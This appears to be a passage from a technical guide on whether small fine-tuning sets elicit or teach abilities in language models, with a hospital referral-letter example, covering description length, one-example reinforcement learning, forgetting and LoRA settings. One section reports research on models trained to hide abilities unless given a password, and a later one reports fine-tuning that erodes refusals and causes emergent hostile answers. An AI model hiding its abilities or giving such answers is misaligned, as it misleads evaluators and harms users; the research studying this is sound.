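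Suppose a strong model can recognize the warning signs of cancer but sorts referral letters by how worried the referring doctor sounds. Training it on a few letters labeled by symptoms could get it to sort by symptoms instead, which would be elicitation. If the hospital wants each letter sorted into one of 50 clinic codes that it invented, the examples have to teach the model the codes, which weren't in its training data. The distinction is less clear if a consultant marks every patient over 75 with a recent fall as urgent. The model can already identify both conditions but has no basis for combining them into this rule. One sentence in the prompt would convey the rule, and people could disagree about whether that sentence brings out an existing capability or adds a new one.

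Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid arguing about prompts by measuring how much a model has to learn from the data. Their measure is

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

The first term adds up the model's loss on each of the n training examples just before it trains on that example. The second is the total loss the finished model would have on n new examples. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. If the loss on the letters starts at 1.5 bits and drops to its final level of 0.5 after five letters, the EDL is 5 bits. If it falls steadily over all 100 letters, the EDL is about 50 bits, although the finished models are equally good. Random labels give an EDL of about zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new examples.

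Elicitation can need very little data because the examples only have to identify the right task among those the model can already perform. Suppose the model could sort letters by any of 1,000 plausible rules. Identifying the right one takes about 10 bits, and a label with three possible values gives at most 1.6 bits on average, so seven well-chosen letters could be enough. Real letters don't divide the rules so evenly, and consultants make mistakes, but the model would still need dozens of examples rather than thousands.

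Teaching takes more examples because they have to cover the material, and no training method can recover a made-up code that never appears in them. Donoway and colleagues compare teaching to collecting a full set of coupons. If the 50 clinic codes are equally common, the department needs about 225 letters on average to see every code, and 100 letters would leave six or seven unseen.

Donoway and colleagues offer these toy models as illustrations. *Bits That Count* applied the same measure to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and sometimes one example was enough.

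The change to the weights can also be tiny. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, fewer than the 65,536 in the rank-8 LoRA for a single weight matrix described earlier. But the experiment limited the number of parameters, not the number of examples, so it is only indirect evidence about how much data elicitation needs.

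### Models trained to hide an ability

It is usually hard to tell whether fine-tuning has elicited an ability or taught it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities that models already had. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned these "password-locked" models on good answers to prompts without the password. The models certainly had the ability, so their score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

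For programming and competition mathematics, training on a single good answer from GPT-4 was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and training on 512 answers wasn't much better than training on four. Multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written solution is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise. On a fourth task, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, a few demonstrations also produced most of the gain from fine-tuning, but fine-tuning never reached the score the model got when given the password.

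The consultant's one-word categories are more like the exam answers than the written solutions, so the hospital might need a few hundred letters even if the model already has the necessary medical judgement. Having the consultant write out the reasoning for 20 letters might work better than collecting many more bare labels, although Greenblatt and colleagues didn't compare those two options.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model did better than Llama but often remained far below its own hidden ability, no matter how many examples it received. Good demonstrations didn't have to cover every kind of problem. With 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, the model recovered its performance in the others, and training on programming alone could also restore its performance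 in mathematics.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where people can recognise a good answer but not write one. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the programming ability. It worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at the subject that the locked model gave hardly any correct answers to reward.

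An ability hidden by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to bring back. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models with the password from the start, and these took two to four times as much data to unlock. The hidden ability was also one the model had specifically practised, so an ability that is merely implicit in pretraining could take more examples. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) hid abilities with a different method and again found fine-tuning the most effective way to recover them, while putting examples in the prompt worked reasonably well.

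### A thousand worked solutions or fewer

Small sets of worked solutions have also had large effects on models that were never locked. *LIMO* (2025) proposed that a model needs only hundreds of examples to reason well if it learned enough mathematics in pretraining and has room to write out long solutions. Its model beat models trained on 100 times as much data by 40.5 points. This shows that a few hundred good solutions can train a better model than a far larger collection, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of examples, because the *LIMO* solutions were also unusually detailed.

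Training on so little data is quick. *s1* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems with written reasoning. The loss covered both the reasoning and the answers. Five passes over the data took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours.

In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 examples were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in the same 32B model. The examples were solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a strong reasoning model. Someone with 29 labelled problems but no worked solutions has much less to train on, unless another model can supply the solutions.

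### Reinforcement learning from one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the dataset to a single mathematics problem. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. It initially solved 36.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. After reinforcement learning on the best single problem, it solved 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

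One of the problems that worked well was to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The training software copied it 128 times to fill a batch and sampled eight answers to each copy, so every step used 1,024 attempts at the same problem. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it ended in the listed answer, 12.8, and 0 otherwise. Before this training, the model could already do everything except reliably calculate the final cube root, which is closer to 12.7.

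The model learned to solve the sail problem within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising for many hundreds more. After about 1,400 steps, it began to fill its solutions to the sail problem with multilingual gibberish, though it still wrote normal solutions to the test problems. By then it had made more than a million attempts, so the method reduces the number of labels needed but not the amount of computation.

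The model was clearly not learning mathematics from the sail problem. Wang and colleagues tested several simpler ways to get the same improvement. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests, with the sail problem as the single example:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.6 | 22.4 | 17.5 |
| Example in the prompt, no training | 25.5 | 37.4 | not reported |
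| Reward for any readable final answer | 29.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Reward for the correct answer | 35.0 | 40.2 | 19.0 |
| Reward for the correct answer, 1,209 examples | 35.9 | 42.8 | 19.8 |

On the 1.5B model, two-thirds of the gain came from rewarding any final answer that the software could read, right or wrong. Better answer placement doesn't fully explain this part of the gain, because the untrained model scored almost the same on MATH500 when a second model judged its answers regardless of format. About 40% of the untrained model's responses ended in repeated text, so training may have helped largely by getting it to finish its solutions. Rewarding the correct answer added another 5.8 points.

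On the 7B model, putting the sail problem and the model's own solution in the prompt achieved 84% of the gain from training. The choice of example mattered a lot, since four standard examples from Qwen's developers left the average slightly below the untrained model's.

The experiment also used more labels than the one in its single training example. Wang and colleagues found the sail problem by training on all 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much the model's success rate varied. Under Perez and colleagues' counting rule, the experiment used 1,209 labels, plus the test problems that Wang and colleagues used to choose when to stop training. However, the choice of problem mattered less than this search suggests. Training on almost any one of the problems they tried raised the 1.5B model's MATH500 score by about 30 points or more. The exceptions were two problems for which the model almost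 never produced the listed answer.

Training on one referral letter is unlikely to produce the same result. If the letter's label is "urgent", the model can most easily earn the reward by calling every letter urgent. That shortcut isn't available for problems with a huge range of possible answers, such as the mathematics problems on which Wang and colleagues mainly tested the method.

### Does it work only on Qwen models?

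The Llama model in the table had less ability for training to bring out than the Qwen models did. It gained 1.5 points from the sail problem, while they gained 17 or 18. It gained little from the 1,209 problems either, so one example was still nearly as good as many.

Qwen responds unusually well to training with meaningless rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

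The review describes three competing explanations and considers the question open. One is that the training algorithm amplifies the model's existing tendencies, and Qwen's tendency to reason in a style resembling computer code helps. Another is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. The third is that stronger models suffer less from random rewards, which have also improved some models outside the Qwen family.

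There is good evidence that memorisation plays some part. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only brought it up to the score it already got without the chat template, the standard text that wraps a user's question. Removing the template requires no training or labels. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in the newer Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo models. Random rewards brought little or no improvement on a test that Qwen hadn't memorised.

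Wang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. After training on the sail problem, the 7B model's score rose from 12.1% to 23.8% on the 2024 AIME, but only from 6.7% to 10.8% on the 2025 exam, which was held after the model's release. Each exam has only 30 questions, so the difference between the two gains could be luck. Memorised answers also can't explain why rewarding the correct answer to a single problem worked better than rewarding any readable answer.

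Other gains depend on how the experimenter scores the answers. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) examined published models that had improved on general multiple-choice tests after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The scoring programs often looked for a boxed answer, and the trained models were more likely to box theirs. When Lyu scored the same outputs with a program that also recognised answers in ordinary text, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0. One larger pair of models, with 32 billion parameters, showed almost no such effect. Lyu didn't test models trained on one example, but the finding is a reason for caution about *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), which reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology.

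The differences between model families seem to come from pretraining. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on training sets of 8 to 2,048 examples. Further pretraining on mathematics made Llama respond to reinforcement learning much as Qwen did. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an earlier and a later version of the same OLMo 2 model on the same responses and random rewards, and the later version gained more on average. In *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026), an OLMo model learned its training problems as readily as Llama and Qwen did, but got no better at new ones. These results would be expected if the examples bring out an ability that the model must first gain in pretraining.

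It also helps explain the poor result for fine-tuning in *Weak-for-Strong*. GPT-4o-mini had already been trained extensively to follow instructions and show its reasoning, so fine-tuning probably had little left to elicit on exam questions. Similarly, Wang and colleagues got only limited gains from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a version of their main model that its developers had already trained to solve problems on request.

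### Do larger models need fewer examples?

A larger model has usually learned more tasks in pretraining, so it should more often need examples only to show it which task to perform. The clearest evidence is the experiment in which 29 solutions from DeepSeek R1 greatly improved the 32B model, while the 7B and 1.5B versions gained little or got worse. The 32B model also improved a great deal with a rank-1 LoRA that had only 0.03% as many trainable parameters, so the difference wasn't simply that it had more capacity to absorb the examples.

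The smaller models got better at predicting R1's text but not at solving problems. They may have lacked the ability to solve them, or had it but been unable to use R1's long, elaborate style of reasoning. The sail problem result suggests the second explanation for at least some small models, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved greatly when it learned from its own solutions. Password-locked models of about 7 billion parameters also needed only one or a few demonstrations. In both cases, though, the models had already practised the task extensively.

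Size is therefore only a rough guide to how many examples a model needs. A small model trained on a lot of mathematics can need fewer mathematics examples than a larger general one. A strong model that needs very few examples may also gain very little from them if its developer has already brought out the ability.

### Predicting how many examples a task needs

An easy way to look for a hidden ability is to let the model try each problem many times. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The higher pass@k was before reinforcement learning, the better the model generally did afterwards. Pass@k is little use for the referral letters, because a model guessing randomly among three categories will pick the right one at least once in 16 attempts 99.8% of the time.

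*Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Je and Raffel, 2025) presents a method that works for classification. Je and Raffel first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks, using seven dataset sizes from 50 to 5,000 examples. The model improved almost immediately on some tasks but barely improved on others until it had hundreds of examples or more. Its accuracy before fine-tuning didn't reliably predict which tasks would improve quickly.

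The method runs the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples, and the user labels 32 from the 10% on which the model is least confident. For each of the 32, the software computes the gradient, which is how training on that example would change the model's weights. CoS-Low is the median cosine similarity over all pairs of gradients. The similarity is 1 if two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they conflict. A high CoS-Low means that training on the different examples would change the model in similar ways, so a few of them should be enough. CoS-Low would presumably be low for fifty unrelated clinic codes, because their gradients would point in many directions.

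A straight line fitted to the other tasks converts CoS-Low into a prediction of data efficiency. For the Llama model it is

AUC = 0.310 + 0.545 × CoS-Low

AUC is the area under a curve that shows how performance rises with the number of examples. Performance runs from 0, the score before training, to 1, the higher of human-level accuracy and the best score observed. The number of examples n is on a logarithmic scale, which also runs from 0 to 1 and ends at 5,000. Je and Raffel assume that the curve has the form

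performance = xᵖ, where x = log n / log 5,000 and p = (1 − AUC)/AUC

The area under xᵖ is 1/(p + 1), so this choice of p gives the predicted AUC. If the referral letters had a CoS-Low of 0.21, the average for the 30 tasks, the AUC would be 0.42 and p would be 1.36. A hundred letters would take the model 43% of the way to its ceiling. If it starts at 70% accuracy and the ceiling is 90%, it would reach about 79%. Getting 80% of the way to the ceiling would take roughly 1,400 letters.

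The predicted AUC was off by 0.086 on average. Using 32 random examples instead of low-confidence ones raised the error to 0.124, and using the model's confidence alone gave 0.133. Even an error of 0.086 would still change the estimate of 1,400 examples for the letters to anything from about 850 to 2,000. When Je and Raffel used the method to decide how much data to collect for 80% of the possible gain, it led to 748 unnecessary labels per task on average and one extra training run. Labelling 5,000 examples from the start led to 3,209 unnecessary labels, while adding labels in stages led to none but took four extra runs.

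For a department with 100 letters, the method is therefore less useful for choosing between 80 and 100 than for deciding whether to collect hundreds more. It also requires access to the model's gradients, which in practice means an open-weight model. The line has to be fitted separately for each model. Je and Raffel needed 210 fine-tuning runs to fit it for Llama, although others can reuse their result.

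The predictions are worst when the model never gets near the assumed ceiling. On MMLU and on MedMCQA, which has medical entrance exam questions on 2,400 topics, the model was still below about 75% of human-level performance after 10,000 examples. Both tests require knowing many separate facts, and 32 examples can't show how many of them the model is missing.

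## When does fine-tuning on a small set make a strong model worse?

Je and Raffel's formula starts at the untrained model's score and can only go up. Real training runs can end below where they started, or below what a prompt achieves, as GPT-4o-mini's did on DROP. The model may memorise its examples, learn to skip its reasoning, drift from its usual way of writing, or learn new facts and lose old ones. The training settings may also be wrong. These problems look alike in a single accuracy score but have different remedies.

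### Memorising a small training set

A model overfits when it learns details that predict the labels in its training set but not elsewhere. If most of the urgent letters in the training set come from one surgery, the model can lower its loss by recognising that surgery's letterhead.

Choosing a low LoRA rank won't prevent the model from memorising the department's labels. A hundred labels with three possible values hold at most 158 bits of information. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a LoRA of rank 1, the lowest possible, adds about 3 million parameters to Llama-3.1-8B, and earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. That is enough to store the labels tens of thousands of times over.

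Small sets also make training erratic. Each update depends on a handful of letters, so a few unusual ones can push the weights in a bad direction. Two runs that differ only in the order of the letters can end with different scores.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on sets of 1,000 examples from medicine, finance, law and psychology. Each model gained less than a point on average across eight tests, but Llama got worse on four of them and Qwen on three. The table shows the averages and each model's largest loss. In ContractNLI, the model decides whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a statement, and in FPB it decides whether a piece of financial news is positive, negative or neutral.

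| Training data | Llama, average | Llama, ContractNLI | Qwen, average | Qwen, FPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 59.9 | 73.5 | 80.1 |
| 1,000 domain examples | 68.7 | 41.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| The same plus 9,000 random general examples | 74.3 | 66.5 | 72.9 | 65.2 |
| The same plus 9,000 selected general examples | 76.6 | 70.6 | 78.6 | 85.3 |

The general examples came from a collection of 1.8 million questions with written reasoning. Adding a random sample of them raised Llama's score on ContractNLI above its level before fine-tuning, but lowered Qwen's score on FPB further. The selection method compares gradients, as Je and Raffel's does, and picks the general examples that would change the weights in the same direction as the domain examples. With these examples added instead, both models scored higher on all eight tests than they did before fine-tuning. The selection took about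 31 hours on one A100 GPU.

Adding general data helped most when there were few domain examples. On TFNS, which classifies financial tweets, Llama scored 57.2 before training and 54.6 after training on 100 domain examples. Adding 900 selected general examples raised the score to 68.6. With 2,000 domain examples, adding general data raised the score by only 3.7 points.

Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, but there may be other causes. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reasoning for training examples that had none, so some of the losses could come from imitating another model's text. The general examples may also have improved the models directly, by training them further on reasoning through questions. Fine-tuning on the ContractNLI examples lowered Llama's score by 18.8 points but raised Qwen's by 2.9, so the dataset alone isn't enough to predict whether fine-tuning will do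 harm.

Early stopping is a simpler remedy for overfitting. The department saves a copy of the model after each pass through the training set and keeps the copy that does best on letters outside that set. It has to set aside some of its labeled letters for this comparison, but it doesn't need extra data.

### Learning to skip the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. If the training answers contain only a category, fine-tuning trains the model to name a category immediately, without the working. This can greatly reduce accuracy on tasks where the working matters. An older OpenAI model scored 20.6% on school mathematics after training on worked solutions, but 5.2% after training on answers alone.

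In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate reasoning section. They then tested the models on chemistry, school mathematics and programming. They measured overall accuracy, how often a reply contained complete, non-empty reasoning, and how accurate the replies that did were.

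On chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing valid reasoning, yet their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. Qwen3-8B got worse at mathematics, which wasn't in the training data. Its overall accuracy there fell to 80%, and it reasoned properly on only 60% of the problems. It got 98% of those right, which implies that it solved only about 53% of the others. The others may have been harder, so the missing reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

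The format of the training data also mattered. One format puts an empty reasoning section before each answer, which teaches the model to open the section and immediately close it. The other omits the section. Llama-R1-8B produced no valid reasoning on chemistry when trained without the section, but did so in 71% of replies when trained with the empty one. Qwen3-8B, however, did better on mathematics when trained without the section. The default format was worse for three of the four models.

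The cheapest remedy is loss masking, which keeps the empty reasoning section in the training data but excludes its tokens from the loss, so the model isn't trained to leave its reasoning empty. Masking preserved most of the valid reasoning on mathematics and programming for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B. A more expensive remedy is to have another model write the missing reasoning. Qwen3-8B reached 55% on chemistry after training on reasoning from GPT-5-mini, compared with 44% to 47% with masking. But the same remedy failed for Olmo-3-7B, which often left its reasoning unfinished and produced valid reasoning on only 22% of the mathematics problems.

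Training on answers without reasoning can also lower accuracy on the task itself. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, trained Olmo-3-7B-Think this way on medical questions. Its accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its average reply shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. The replies were still long, so the model hadn't stopped reasoning altogether. A different training method raised its accuracy to 43.7% with the same data.

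### Imitating text the model would not have written

Training on correct answers with complete reasoning can still make a model worse if someone else wrote them. When a training answer contains a token to which the model gives probability p, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets about ten times the increase of one with a probability of 0.9. If the consultant writes in clipped notes full of abbreviations, much of the change to the weights comes from the style rather than the medical judgement.

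Researchers measure how far training has moved a model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) · log[π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

Here π₀ gives the original model's probabilities, π gives the fine-tuned model's, and the sum runs over every possible reply y to an input x. Suppose the original model gives a letter a 50% chance of being "urgent", 30% of "soon" and 20% of "routine". The divergence is 0.02 if training changes these to 60%, 25% and 15%, and 0.52 if training changes them to 90%, 5% and 5%.

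Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use with dozens of settings, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. The benchmark scores hardly changed after reinforcement learning but fell after supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the new task was mathematics. The KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image classifier, where they could measure the divergence more precisely, it explained 96%, while the size of the change to the weights explained at most 58%.

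Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain this. It trains the model on its own replies, and it penalises wrong ones. To separate the two effects, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a model only on its own correct replies, sampled during training. The model forgot as little as it did with ordinary reinforcement learning. When they instead used right and wrong answers from another source, it forgot about as much as it did with supervised fine-tuning. Training on its own replies is therefore what protects the model.

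Supervised fine-tuning can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning if the training answers are close to what the model would have written. In the image experiment, where each picture had many correct labels, supervised training on the labels closest to the original model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

The hospital department could have the model write its reasoning and a category several times for each letter, then train it on the replies whose category matches the consultant's label. The training answers would then contain reasoning in the model's own style. Some of that reasoning would be bad, since a random guess among three categories is right a third of the time.

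Self-distillation goes further by using a demonstration to guide the model's own writing. One copy of the model, the student, sees only the question, while a second copy, the teacher, also sees an expert's answer. The student writes a reply, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of a set of tool-use problems by itself and all of them with the matching demonstration in its prompt. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's replies and found valid reasoning in every one, so it wasn't just copying. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning. Self-distillation also beat supervised fine-tuning in the earlier Tinker example.

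The student has to write fresh replies throughout training. Using saved replies from the same teacher instead gave smaller gains on tool use. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for programming, where a model trained on the teacher's saved successes learned less and forgot more.

Self-distillation needs a model that is good at learning from its prompt. On chemistry questions, it scored lower than supervised fine-tuning when both used a 3B model, but 4 points higher with a 7B model and 7 points higher with a 14B model. It takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. The trained model may pick up stray phrases such as "Based on the text", even when there is no text. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had difficulty using self-distillation to turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model, because that requires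 a large change in how the model writes.

### Learning facts the model did not have

Suppose the hospital opens a clinic for patients who fall, and the consultant starts marking some letters "routine" because the clinic will see those patients anyway. The model has no information about the clinic. It can still memorise the labels, but this may make its other answers less reliable.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by sorting facts into known and unknown before fine-tuning. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S model each question with ten different prompts, collected 17 answers per prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

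The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped early, after 5 to 10 passes, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and the harm was severe. A copy trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 passes. Its accuracy on questions that the original model had consistently answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

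A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same for unknown facts. If half of the training facts are unknown and the model has learned only the known half, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6%. This drops to 36.4% once the model has learned the unknown half too.

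The damage also spread to types of question that weren't in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another possible mechanism from earlier work, in which learning a new fact makes the words of the answer more likely even in unrelated contexts.

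Besides stopping early, a developer can remove the unknown facts or change their answers to "I don't know". With half the training facts unknown, changing the answers raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%. But the model answered only 58.7% of all questions, so the share it got right overall fell to about 36%. That could be worthwhile for a hospital, where a consultant can read the letters the model leaves unsorted.

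Making new facts usable is also hard. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 50 questions and answers about recent news. The model memorised every answer, but got only 56% right when the researchers reworded the questions. When they changed the date to one in the future, so that the model should have declined to answer, it declined only 6% of the time. GPT-4o-mini got 98% of the reworded questions right, but did no better with changed dates. The two Gemini 1.5 models, fine-tuned through Google's service, learned no more than a few of the answers.

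Replacing old facts was harder still. The OpenAI models memorised nearly all of a set of invented new names for programming functions, but used them correctly in only 10% of coding questions. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, give a possible explanation, using a mathematical model that treats fine-tuning as weighing new evidence against what the model learned in pretraining. When the old answer has more support from pretraining than the new one, the number of examples that guarantees learning rises by

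8B / ε

B is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the old answer's support to the new one's, and ε is the average evidence each example provides for the new answer. If the old answer has 100 times as much support, B is 4.6. With an ε of 0.5, the guarantee requires about 74 additional examples. This is a cautious upper limit, so real models may need fewer.

More recent methods can teach facts better when there is a lot of text about each fact. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used articles about natural disasters in 2025 and a set of questions and answers about five times as long as the articles. The model got every detail right on 80% of test questions after supervised fine-tuning and 89% after self-distillation. The untrained model got 91% when given the relevant article in its prompt. But old knowledge is still at risk. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning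 a model on new people quickly damaged what it had learned about others, and that mixing in old examples only partly prevented this. The hospital would do better to describe the new clinic in a sentence or two in the prompt.

### Learning rate, passes and rank

The learning rate controls how much the weights change at each update. If it is too high, training can overshoot and damage the model. If it is too low, the fine-tuned model behaves much like the original and, though undamaged, can score below the prompted baseline because it no longer has the examples in its prompt.

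Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times higher. For runs of fewer than about 100 updates, the ratio may be closer to 15. Using a full fine-tuning rate for LoRA will probably train the model too weakly, and the reverse may make training unstable.

Fine-tuning on 100 examples can involve very different amounts of training, because the number of updates depends on the number of passes and on the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each update. With 100 letters in batches of eight, three passes give 39 updates. With 30 passes, the maximum that Wu and colleagues used, and a batch size of one, there would be 3,000.

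Rank has less effect on the best learning rate than one might expect. In practice, LoRA software multiplies the learned addition by a constant:

W = W0 + (α/r)BA

Dividing by the rank r largely cancels the effect of having more parameters. Thinking Machines set α to 32 and found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* treats the remaining differences as more important and proposes a formula for adjusting the learning rate when the rank changes.

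The choice of layers matters more than the rank. Many users apply LoRA only to a model's attention layers, which move information between tokens. Thinking Machines got better results by applying it to the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. This was true even when both versions had about the same number of trainable parameters, so raising the rank doesn't make up for choosing the wrong layers.

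For supervised fine-tuning, these experiments measured loss rather than accuracy, and even their small dataset had 10,000 examples. The recommended settings are a sensible starting point for 100 letters, but the best settings could be quite different.

### Damage outside the task

If the department uses its fine-tuned copy only to sort letters, it may not matter that the copy has become worse at programming. Losing other abilities does matter if the same copy also summarises letters or answers questions from staff. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that LoRA fine-tuning improved Thomson Reuters' models on the target tasks but made their other abilities worse. Lorica gives no figures.

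LoRA keeps the original weights, so this problem is easy to contain. The department can apply the learned addition when it sorts letters and use the original model for everything else. One server can hold many of these additions for the same model. A frozen model with an adviser also keeps its abilities.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ten examples chosen to weaken refusals raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from about 2% to almost 90%. Ordinary instruction data with no harmful content raised the rate from about 5% to about a third. High learning rates and small batches increased the damage, while mixing safety examples into the training data reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. Because harmless data can have this effect,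 developers need to test refusals again after training, even if they have screened the data.

Narrow training can change a model's behaviour even more broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect was much weaker with 500 examples. It disappeared when the user in each training example asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason.

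OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same problem after training on incorrect health advice. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it. Correctly marked referral letters are unlikely to cause the problem, but the risk is another reason for a hospital to check its training answers for errors and to test the model on more than the task it was trained for.

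### Diagnosing a fine-tuned model that scores below its prompt

Suppose the department's original model agrees with the consultant on 74 of the 100 letters when it has examples in its prompt. A fine-tuned copy, trained for three passes on the categories alone and scored by cross-validation, agrees on 62. Only the prompted model is right on 20 of the letters, and only the copy is right on eight. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time, so the copy is probably worse.

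The following measurements narrow down the cause. The numbers are invented, but the department could collect all of them with its 100 letters.

| Measurement | Department's result | A result that would suggest another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Original model without examples in its prompt | 70 | About 62: training changed little, so the learning rate or number of updates may be too low |
| Fine-tuned copy on its own training letters | 80% | Near 100%: it has memorised them |
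| Score on held-out letters after each pass | 64, 63, 62 | A higher score after the first pass, then a steep fall: too many passes |
| Three training runs in different random orders | 61, 62, 64 | Widely scattered scores: unstable training, perhaps from too high a learning rate |
| Original model with the hospital's local rules added to its prompt | 75 | A jump to 85: the model lacked facts that the labels depend on |
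| Held-out replies that contain reasoning | 40 of 100 | Nearly all: the reasoning has survived |

In the last row, the original model reasons about every letter, but the copy reasons about only 40 of the 100. The copy is right on 30 of those 40 (75%) and on 32 of the other 60 (53%). The prompted model gets 44 of those 60 right (73%), so they aren't much harder than the rest.

The KL divergence would be high whether the copy had stopped reasoning or was imitating an unfamiliar style, so a better test is to make the copy reason about the 60 letters by starting each reply with the opening words of an analysis. If it then gets 43 right, its total rises to 73, and the missing reasoning explains nearly the whole loss. The department can retrain with loss masking or on the model's own correct replies.

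If the score stays near 62 even with reasoning, training has damaged the model's judgement itself. The department should then retrain on the model's own correct replies to the same letters, with the same number of updates. If the score recovers, that suggests the form of the original training answers caused the damage. If it stays low, the labels and the learning rate should be checked next.

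## Do a few examples help more in the prompt than in the weights?

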